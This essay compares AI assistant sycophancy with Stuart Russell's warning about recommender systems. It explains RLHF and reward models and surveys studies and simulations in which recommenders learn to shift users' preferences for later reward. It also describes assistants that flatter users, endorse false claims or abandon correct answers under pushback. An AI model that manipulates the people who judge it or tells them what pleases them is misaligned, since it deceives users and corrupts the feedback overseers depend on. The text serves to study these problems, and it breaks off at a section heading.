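# Flattering an evaluator and changing a user: does AI sycophancy fit Russell's warning about recommender systems?

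## How assistants and recommender systems are trained to please people

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show a person next. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that answers requests in conversation. Companies train both on human reactions. Recommenders learn mostly from clicks, likes and viewing time, and assistants learn largely from judgements of written answers. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a system rewarded for clicks will learn to change what its users want, because some wants are easier to serve than others. Assistants have since tended to flatter people and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy, and people often cite this as Russell's warning come true. Whether they are right depends on what the training rewards and whose reactions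 supply the reward.

### How a feed picks its items

A large platform may hold millions of items, too many to score carefully on every visit. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, describes recommendation as a series of stages. Candidate generation cuts the pool to about 500 items that might interest the user. Ranking then scores each one on how engaging it is likely to be, and re-ranking adjusts the order based on how the items relate to one another. The scores depend on how similar users responded to similar posts.

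X, formerly Twitter, published a large part of its ranking code in 2023, so outsiders can see how it scores posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes a system that gathers roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts the user follows. After an initial filter, a neural network estimates the probability that the user will reply to each remaining post, repost it, like it or respond in other ways. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5.

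Suppose the network gives one post a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like. Its score on those three terms is 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05, or 0.33. A second post has a 0.2% chance of a reply, 5% of a repost and 40% of a like. It scores about 0.28, so the first post ranks higher. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, the first post now scores 0.16 and the second 0.26, so their order reverses even though the posts and the user are the same.

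"Engagement" is the umbrella term for the actions in such a sum. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) names two among LinkedIn's targets: "long dwell", which means staying on a post beyond a set time, and "contribution", which means a like, comment or share. A platform can count these cheaply. They are loose evidence of what a user values, since an angry reply adds as much to the count as a grateful one. (X's network also predicts negative feedback, which catches some of the difference.)

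The predictions also depend heavily on what people already do. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.69 on Instagram between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's past rate of liking. Someone who likes nearly everything will get high predictions for nearly every post, regardless of its content.

### How an assistant is made

An assistant starts as a network that developers train to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of writing. After this stage, called pretraining, the model has learned a good deal but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a pretrained model that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued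 with text about the governor of Florida and a deadline for internet gambling rules. A model that had been through the later stages answered in two sentences.

The first of those stages is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate chosen example answers so that it learns the question-and-answer format. The next is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that people, or a model of people, prefer. In this stage, people only have to say which of two answers is better, rather than write the right answer themselves.

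Suppose a user has written a twenty-minute speech for a sister's wedding and asks a model whether it is good. The model produces two answers. One calls the speech moving and says the guests will love it. The other says that the childhood story is the best part and that the rest needs cutting to about five minutes. A rater reads both and picks the first, perhaps because it is kinder.

Developers collect many thousands of such choices and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a person. In the usual form, which goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry, the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the gap between their scores:

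P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b)))

If two answers have equal scores, the network predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either one. If the scores differ by one point, it predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and if they differ by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If raters tend to pick the kinder answer about speeches, kinder answers about speeches will score well.

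In the last step, the assistant answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the assistant from learning to produce nonsense that scores well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established this method at OpenAI with a system called InstructGPT. Its training used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning prompts needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers.

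Leading assistants now go through many more rounds of training than this. Some methods train directly on the paired choices, without a separate reward model. Other language models supply part of the feedback. Developers have also added a large stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. Flattery does not help code pass its tests, so the stages based on preferences matter most for sycophancy.

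### Policy, reward, episode and horizon

A policy is the rule, learned in training, by which a system chooses what to say or show. In the wedding speech example, the policy is the set of probabilities that the assistant, given this user's message, will praise the speech, suggest cuts or do something else. The reward is the number that training is designed to increase. It might be 1.8 for the praise and 0.8 for the advice to cut.

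An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up rewards, and it can range from one answer to many sessions. In ordinary RLHF, Lambert explains, an episode is one prompt and one completion. The user asks about the speech, the assistant answers, and the reward model scores the answer. The training horizon is how far ahead a reward can come and still be credited to an action. Here it ends with the answer, so the total doesn't include how the guests react to the speech or whether the user comes back. Training that counts only the immediate reward of each action is called myopic.

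Reinforcement learning in general has no such limit. Its standard objective is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(T−1)r_(T−1)

where T is the number of steps in the episode and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With T = 1 only the first term is left. Now suppose that a developer let the episode run over five sessions with the same user and collected a rating at the end of each. With γ at 0.9, the rating after the fifth session would count at about 66% of its value towards the answer given in the first, and an answer that earned little on the day could still be the best choice if it led to better ratings later. (RLHF software often sets γ to 1, which looks far-sighted. It applies to the fragments of words within a single answer.)

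"Myopic" describes the training. A model trained this way can still write a sensible ten-year savings plan, because a rater can read the plan today and approve of it.

It is harder to say whether recommenders are myopic. Each prediction in the weighted sum looks myopic because it concerns the response to an item on show now. But on Instagram, according to Chen and colleagues, an automatic procedure tunes the weights in live tests against a few headline measures. The company's core measures of visits and retention are sessions and daily active users. Tuning can therefore introduce longer-term aims even when each prediction concerns only an immediate response.

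### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a person when this is not warranted. The everyday word implies a motive, since a human sycophant wants to gain something. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, a review of 70 papers and survey of 106 researchers, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) treat sycophancy as a pattern in what models produce, regardless of intention, because most experiments cannot observe intention.

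The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. For example, a user says that wedding speeches normally last twenty minutes, and the assistant agrees. Some researchers use the term only for cases like this. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define a policy's sycophancy as how strongly its answers endorse the user's view, on average, across prompts where that view is false.

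A related behaviour is dropping a correct answer under pushback. For example, an assistant says that a twenty-minute speech is too long, the user objects, and the assistant then says that the length is fine. The experts in Ye and colleagues' study gave this behaviour the highest sycophancy rating of the 24 they assessed. Researchers often test for it just by asking "Are you sure?" *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as one of five common methods.

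An assistant can give unearned praise even when no fact is in dispute. It can flatter the user's work, by calling a speech moving, or the user, by calling them a born speaker, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) counts both. The experts rated unwarranted praise of the user 1.74 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3 where positive scores mean sycophantic.

The assistant can also approve of what the user does or plans to do. Suppose the user plans to tell a story that the sister has asked to keep private, and the assistant calls the plan brave and honest. Studies of this kind of sycophancy use personal conflicts in which a community has largely agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, and check whether the model sides with that person anyway.

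Experts agree less beyond these cases. Ye and colleagues found that the reliability of any one expert's ratings, measured against another's, was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect, although the average over all 106 experts was very stable. Deferential tone and softened criticism scored close to neutral. Model rankings also depend on which form of sycophancy is tested. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on another that tests social validation. An announcement that a new model is "less sycophantic" therefore means little unless it specifies which form has declined.

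Warranted agreement is not sycophancy. If a user's speech lasts five minutes and is funny, "it's good" is the right answer. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) first decide whether the user's claim holds up, then classify the reply, and count only what they call inappropriate agreement as sycophancy. They treat a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate fault. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) adds the useful condition that the user's cue must have changed the answer, so an assistant that would have made the same mistake for anybody is wrong but not sycophantic.

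Preferences need to be treated separately from factual claims. A user who wants a sentimental speech is not making an error, and an assistant that helps write one is doing its job. Batzner and colleagues find that research does not clearly distinguish sycophancy from personalization. The distinction will probably stay unclear as long as researchers test for agreement without establishing whether the user was wrong about a fact or was expressing a preference.

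### Who judges and who is served

The evaluator supplies the approval used in training. It can be a paid rater, a user pressing thumbs-up, or a model that imitates their judgements. The user is the person the deployed system serves. In a feed, they are usually the same person, since the person whose clicks train the system also sees what it picks next.

With assistants, the person who rates an answer is often not the user who asked for it. The rater who preferred the warm answer about the wedding speech did not write the speech and will not deliver it. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers but hired 40 contractors to write the example answers and compare the outputs. They acknowledged that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly those contractors and the researchers themselves. Lambert reports that professional workforces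 still produce the preference data for the most popular models.

Some evaluators are also users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare three public collections of preference data. In one, users of an open website vote on answers to their own questions. In another, crowdworkers choose as if they had written the request, and in the third, annotators in five countries judge answers for a project on diverse values. Any user who presses a thumbs-up button also becomes an evaluator. Rating might affect the raters too, and Lambert lists how repeated labelling shifts a rater's preferences among the field's open questions.

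An assistant that flatters has learned to win the approval of someone who may or may not be the person it is talking to. Does it use people's judgements as they are, or does it change the people who judge?

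## Russell's argument about recommender systems, premise by premise

Russell makes his argument in a short passage of *Human Compatible* about the algorithms that select content on social media. Companies typically design these algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell writes that the solution "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to learn what people like and show it to them. An algorithm can more easily supply a predictable user with items they will click on, and people with extreme political views, he adds, tend to be more predictable. So the algorithm learns to alter the user's mind, because doing so increases its reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism and possibly the end of NATO among the consequences.

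The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system's reward is engagement added up over time.
2. The content that people see alters their preferences.
3. Some preferences are easier to serve than others, for instance because the people who hold them click more predictably.
4. The learning process can detect the later gain from altering someone, and can act on it.
5. So the system learns to alter its users.

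Predictable users can bring more clicks because a recommender can learn what they click on and show them only that. Suppose two people see a feed that is half gardening and half politics. One clicks on 45% of the posts of each kind, while the other clicks on 90% of the political posts and none of the gardening ones, so both click on 45% of the feed. Once a recommender has learned their habits, it can show the second person only politics and get a click 90% of the time, but the first person's rate stays at 45% whatever it shows. If the first person acquired the second's habits, the recommender could get twice as many clicks from them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, gives two further reasons why some preferences might be easier to serve. There may be more content available for them,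 and strong tastes may produce more engagement than lukewarm ones.

The passage mentions only the probability of a click, which could mean just the next click, but the argument works only if the system maximizes total clicks over time. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of what her feed now shows her. She would click on only 20% of another kind of item at first, but after twenty of them her tastes would change and she would click on 45% from then on. Over 100 items, the present feed gets 30 clicks. The feed that changes her gets 4 clicks from the first twenty items and 36 from the other eighty, for a total of 40. A myopic system, which considers only the next click, would keep the present feed because 30% is higher than 20%.

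### Extreme posts also get clicks at once

A forum discussion from April 2021 contains most of the best-known doubts about the argument. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sophisticated enough system would change preferences in principle, but was surprised by the claim that this was already happening. zdgroff reasoned that changing people is hard, so any gain from making them more predictable would be tiny compared with noise and with the gain from showing people what they already want to click on.

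The point about noise is weaker than it looks, at least for a large platform. If altering a user raised her click rate from 30% to only 30.5%, telling the two rates apart by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 130,000 observations at each rate, which a large platform collects very quickly. It is harder to trace the improvement back to particular items that the user saw weeks earlier, among thousands of others.

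zdgroff also distinguished preferences from information. If YouTube introduces someone to a channel they had never heard of, they may click on its later videos, and an algorithm could profit from making such introductions. But the person may have wanted that sort of video all along. Another participant in the discussion replied that the line is thin, and asked which side of it a disagreement about abortion would fall on. That is a fair question about politics, where what people believe and what they want are hard to pull apart. It doesn't remove the difference in easier cases like the YouTube channel.

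The most damaging reply came from a commenter called reallyeli, who saw no reason to prefer Russell's explanation to a simpler one: people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them. They may then become more extreme and click on more of it. This would produce the outcome Russell describes, even though the algorithm optimizes only for the next click. zdgroff agreed and did not understand why Russell thought this explanation was wrong.

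Another commenter defended Russell by arguing that if preferences are malleable and algorithms are powerful enough to detect this, the pressure to change people will be strong. This is true, but the defense assumes both conditions, which are the points in dispute.

Some participants in the discussion had asked whether algorithms radicalize people "intentionally", and one objected that it is unclear what it would mean for such a model to intend anything. So reallyeli proposed a useful test that avoids the word, asking whether training would still select a model that shows people so much extreme content if that content did not make their views more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because the content would still get immediate clicks.

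Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, make almost the same question precise. They compare the policy a system has learned with the policy the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the system exploits what they call user tampering. Under reallyeli's simpler explanation, the two policies would be much the same.

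### Hiding the incentive from a myopic learner

A second objection is that many recommenders were myopic when Russell wrote, and a myopic system has no incentive to change users for the sake of later rewards. Carroll and colleagues themselves say that recommenders have traditionally aimed at users' current desires, and X's published ranking formula fits this description.

But setting a system's discount factor to zero may not be enough to make it myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses "incentive" for any behaviour that would raise the reward. The incentive is hidden from a learner that would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience. Making a recommender myopic hides the incentive to change users but does not remove it, because changed users would still click more. Altering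 the training later could reveal it.

Their simplest demonstration with reinforcement learning is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 per round, and one that always defects scores −0.5. A myopic agent should still defect, because defecting scores half a point more in the current round. Cooperation represents altering a user, since it gives up reward now for an easier position later. Ordinary myopic learners almost never cooperated.

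Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which tunes the settings of a learning algorithm. It trains many learners in parallel and, at intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though the reward was unchanged and each learner still ignored the future. If a learner happened to cooperate, its earlier moves tended to put it in a good position by the time the outer loop compared learners, so the loop copied it.

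Even without an outer loop, myopia did not always prevent cooperation. An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from experience how much reward each action will bring, was set to ignore all future reward but still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so its estimate of the reward from cooperating included gains that its earlier cooperation had produced.

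The same paper includes a toy news recommender. In this simulation, showing an article raises the user's interest in its topic and also makes that type of user more or less likely to come back. Population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. Among systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, population-based training produced more drift than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, but among weaker systems it produced less. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how far real readers' interests would move.

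The mix of users changed as well, typically until only one type was left. So a system can also make its audience more predictable by driving away the people who are hard to predict. Russell's argument is about altering people, so evidence that a platform's users have become more predictable on average would not be enough to support it.

Commercial feeds have outer loops too. Instagram, for example, automatically tunes its ranking weights, although this is cruder than population-based training, which copies whole networks. If some set of weights made people more habitual users before a live test ended, it would tend to win the test. It is not known whether this has ever happened.

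### Feeds that train on later engagement

Some recommenders now take later engagement into account. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images, has deployed in its home feed, search, related images and notifications. Pinterest wants people to keep coming back, but it can't easily train the recommender on return visits directly because they are rare, come late and are only partly due to any one recommendation. So the company looked for behaviour within a session that predicts returning, and trained on that.

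The main reward is a sum of what the user does after opening an image. Saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session count toward it, and later actions count for less. This is the standard discounted return in reinforcement learning, with one session as the episode. The ranking model learns from logged sessions to predict this total, and it ranks images with higher predictions higher in the feed. In three- to four-week live tests on 1.5% of home feed traffic, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of successful sessions (those with at least one meaningful action) by 0.36% and the number of people active each week by about 0.1%.

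Another of Pinterest's rewards comes closer to Russell's worry. It gives extra weight to images that a user engages with and that are unlike their established interests, on the theory that people who find new uses for the site are more likely to stay. In a test, the share of weekly users with two or more such uses rose by 0.18%. If someone who has only looked at furniture starts saving recipes, the system may have given them a new interest or found one they already had, and the test did not measure which.

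So a working commercial system can use a reward that counts what happens after the click. Here the reward is summed only until the session ends, and a change in what somebody wants would usually take longer than that to increase the reward. The model also learns from records of the order of events, which makes it hard to distinguish an image that made a user keen from one that already keen users tend to open.

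Other companies have used reinforcement learning more directly. One participant in the 2021 discussion cited a paper on Facebook's use of it to decide when to send notifications. The participant said the paper had made them considerably more worried, although it left unclear whether a myopic method would have worked just as well.

A longer horizon need not favour extreme content, either. Xia, Peng and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, train a recommender on the total satisfaction of simulated users over a whole session. They assume that people tire of repetitive feeds, and their system promotes variety. The direction in which a long-horizon recommender pushes people depends on which people are easiest to keep, and Russell's claim that people at the political extremes are the easiest needs separate evidence.

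### Two simulations in which it happens

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simple simulation in which Russell's premises hold, and trained a Q-learning system in it. The system makes 30 recommendations to one of five simulated users, each time choosing a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and scores a point for every click. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and 10% for each of the others, and the "strong right" user is the mirror image. Whenever a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side goes up, to a maximum of 75%. The researchers based this rule on findings that exposure to opposing views can polarize people. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end counts for almost as much as a click at the start.

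The system learned a three-phase strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent most of the first quarter of the episode recommending left-wing and centrist posts, which allowed it to identify the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half it recommended left-wing posts to the user, who was by then more firmly left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom the rule did not affect, got content that matched their initial preferences. The system followed the same phases with users it had not been trained on.

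Showing the strong left user some right-wing posts first can produce more clicks overall. Thirty left-wing posts, each with a 40% chance of a click, would get 12 clicks from this user. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise that chance to its 75% maximum, those eight would get about one click and the remaining 22 left-wing posts about 16, for a total of 17.

reallyeli's objection doesn't apply to this strategy, because a system that maximized only the next click would have no reason to show right-wing posts to someone who clicks on a tenth of them. But the strategy did only slightly better than simpler policies. One that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best got a similar total. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since the system kept learning the manipulative policy even though a less manipulative one did nearly as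 well. The comparison is a little unfair to their system, because the simpler policy also polarizes people, though by accident, since about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side.

Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic recommender with a far-sighted one on the same simulated users. Preferences in their model are directions on a circle, and the users all start near 130°. Users with preferences around 80° or 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The model also assumes, based on work in economics, that users drift towards preferences that suit the content they expect to see. The table gives the average total engagement over 1,000 simulated runs. Its last two columns value the same chosen items by users' initial preferences and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

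| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got about 30% more engagement than the myopic one by gathering users in one part of the circle, where they enjoyed things their earlier selves would have found worthless or slightly worse. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, but it is almost 30%, and a company might disagree.

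The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far, even though its objective did not depend on where they ended up. It served their current tastes, the users adapted to what they were shown, and the next recommendation followed their new tastes. So in this simulation, a change in users that suits the recommender doesn't prove that training rewarded the change, because some of it was a side effect of serving current tastes.

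Both simulations show that Russell's conclusion follows when his premises are true, but they can't show that the premises are true, because the researchers wrote them into the code. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive. They also wrote, three years after *Human Compatible*, that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

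### Experiments on real feeds

Several good experiments have now tested whether feeds change people at all. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, used a browser extension to vary what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. A control group kept the normal ranking, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. These included promoting civil or bridge-building posts and adding news from credible sources.

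Across the five alternatives, affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other) fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year over the past few decades, and the extension did not work on phones. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other side.

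If a platform profits by making people more partisan, a feed that makes them less partisan should reduce the time they spend there. People with such a feed spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These differences combine the appeal of the posts themselves with any effect of changed attitudes, so they can't establish whether hostile users are easier to serve. However, they give no general support to the idea that polarized users are worth more to a platform.

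Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts in order of time. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions on policy and current events. For example, these people gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and had a worse opinion of Ukraine's president. Their partisanship and affective polarization did not change.

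Switching the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, did not change people's opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they keep following them after they switch it off. This could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, found no effect on political attitudes. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who don't in ways the study could not measure.

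*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on what they thought. The paper covers four experiments with 8,883 people. In the main design, participants watched up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four came from the same political side as the last video, and for others the split was even. The sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

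The experiments support a modest version of the claim that content alters preferences. Feeds can shift opinions on current issues within weeks, and can slightly improve or worsen feelings about the other party over months. Neither of the longer experiments followed people after the treatment ended, so it is uncertain how long the effects last. An opinion about a criminal investigation into Donald Trump is also closer to a belief than a preference. The ranking of political priorities is probably the best evidence of changed preferences in these studies. According to a University of St.Gallen summary of the X study, deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

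None of this shows that an algorithm learned to change people because doing so increased its reward. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in X's algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. A system optimized for immediate reactions would pick such posts whether or not they changed anyone's views. If conservative activists were good at getting reactions in 2023, readers would drift conservative even if the system got no reward for the drift. The platform owner's preferences might also have contributed. The drift went in one direction, mainly among Republicans and independents, and polarization did not change. A system that made its users more extreme in order to predict them better should have left a different pattern.

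The experiment that zdgroff proposed in 2021 would get closer. It would expose only one of two groups to a recommender, then put both in the same environment and see whether the exposed group had become more predictable. None of these field experiments reports such a comparison. As reallyeli pointed out, even a positive result would not show why the algorithm had made people more predictable. Reallyeli suggested offering an algorithm two items, one likely to get a click and another less likely to get one but polarizing for the people who do click. If the algorithm consistently chose the second, immediate clicks would be a poor explanation for its choice.

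### What would count as an instance of the warning

A system can anger people, mislead them or even radicalize them without being a case of what Russell described. To be one, it has to change what people want, in a way that lasts, and the change has to make later reward easier to obtain. Something in the process that produced the system must also have counted that later reward. This could be the training itself or an outer loop that selects between versions. Finally, the later reward has to explain the behaviour. If the system's actions had the same immediate effect on people but could not change them, it would have learned to act differently. (The formal definition of an incentive for influence is stricter, and asks whether every best policy under the training objective changes the person.)

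This last condition has to apply to the actions that cause the change. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition is a little too broad here, because it also covers a myopic recommender that only responds to changes in the user. For example, if the recommender detects that a user has moved left politically, it may show them left-wing posts that it would not have shown if users' views never changed.

By this standard, the recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained fits Russell's argument. Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender does not, even though its users also changed. Pinterest's system counts some later reward, but nobody has shown that it changes what people want. X's feed has changed some opinions, but nobody has shown that a later gain from those changes shaped its ranking.

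The clearest sign that a system is far-sighted is that it gives up clicks or approval from a particular person now and gets more from the same person later. The absence of this pattern is weaker evidence that a system is myopic, because the content that changes people may also be what they respond to immediately. In that case, far-sighted and myopic systems may behave identically, and telling them apart requires knowing how they were trained or retraining them with the later reward removed.

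## Exploiting a fixed judgement and changing the person who judges

Most methods for training AI assume that the person giving feedback never changes. They use a single reward function, a rule that assigns a number to everything the system might do, for as long as the system deals with the person. Russell's argument depends on this assumption being false. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption. In its model, which Russell helped to develop, a system's actions can change the person who scores them.

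### A judge who can change

A standard reinforcement learning problem consists of states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the world, and one reward function. The 2024 model adds the person's state of mind, so it has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the outside world
- *A*, the actions open to the system, including doing nothing
- Θ, the possible states of the person's mind, each written θ
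- R_θ, the reward function of a person in state θ, with one such function for each θ
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to s′ and the person from θ to θ′

The last part matters because it lets an action change how the person will judge the next action. Each R_θ covers every action, including those the system might take when the person is in another state. So the model can represent what someone thinks today about being shown something next year, after their views have changed.

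The state θ includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because current methods of learning from feedback cannot separate them. They agree that it would be strange to say someone's reward function has changed because they have just eaten breakfast. A change in θ may therefore be a preference change (a lasting change in what the person wants), a new belief or a passing mood.

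To define influence, the model compares a policy π with π_noop, the policy of always doing nothing. Over an episode of H steps, each policy gives some probability to every possible sequence of the person's states. The policy π influences the person if the two sets of probabilities differ:

P(θ₀, …, θ_(H−1) | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_(H−1) | π_noop)

People change without AI, and this definition allows for that. If someone would have lost interest in gardening anyway, a system they were using at the time does not count as having influenced them.

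A training objective creates an incentive to influence a person when every policy that is best under that objective influences them. If at least one best policy does not, there is no incentive in this sense, although training might still produce one that does.

This definition applies regardless of why the best policies change the person. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards a system only for acting at random. If random actions happen to change people, every best policy changes them, so there is an incentive for influence even though the change is a side effect and the reward has nothing to do with people. The researchers chose a broad definition because side effects can also do harm, and *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* uses a similarly broad one. But Russell's warning is about changes that increase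 the system's reward, so finding an incentive for influence is not enough to tell whether a system fits it.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

The main example in the 2024 paper concerns a man, Bob, who can be in a natural state or an influenced one. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing. The content makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates seeing the content at −100 and being left alone at +10. In his influenced state, he rates seeing it at +100 and being left alone at −100.

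Suppose that Bob starts in his natural state and that each step is scored according to the state he is in at that step. With a horizon of 1, showing him the content earns −100 and doing nothing earns 10. With a horizon of 2, showing it twice earns −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing earns 20. With a horizon of 3, showing it three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 30, so the best policy is now to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

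One might object that the scores were chosen to produce this result. If Bob hated the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could score the first exposure at −1,000, and three steps would no longer be enough to outweigh it. Carroll and colleagues reply that the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep doing this indefinitely. Adding the scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which nothing in the model guarantees.

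Another of their examples shows how much depends on this assumption. A person at first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer inaction by five points both before and after. But over two steps, the system gets a total of 5 + 5 = 10 by doing nothing, and 0 + 25 = 25 by influencing the person once and then doing nothing. The objective therefore rewards the system for making the person a more lenient judge, even though the person never comes to prefer being influenced.

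### Which Bob does the scoring

So far, we have scored each step by Bob's state at that step. We could instead score every step by his initial state or by his final state. The table compares the totals when Bob starts in his natural state.

| Policy and scoring state | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, under any of the three | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Always show the content, initial state scores | −100 | −200 | −300 |
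| Always show the content, current state scores | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always show the content, final state scores | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Under final-state scoring, a short horizon doesn't protect Bob from influence. We should expect the system to influence him even with a horizon of 1, because he gives his verdict after the content has changed him.

Scoring by the initial state protects Bob only if he starts out natural. If he starts out influenced, the best policy keeps him that way, and if he recovers, it influences him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the worry to whole societies, where systems that hold people to their past values could slow the development of new ones.

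Initial-state scoring can also lead an assistant to change a person's mind in an unwanted direction. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, and an assistant could motivate him to become one. He initially approves of this, but once he lives as a poet he dislikes it and would score each further step at −10. The initial-state objective still favours encouraging him because it doesn't count his later opinion.

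The paper compares eight scoring rules and finds that each either allows undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be of much use. For assistants, the more pressing question is which rule their training resembles.

### Where RLHF fits

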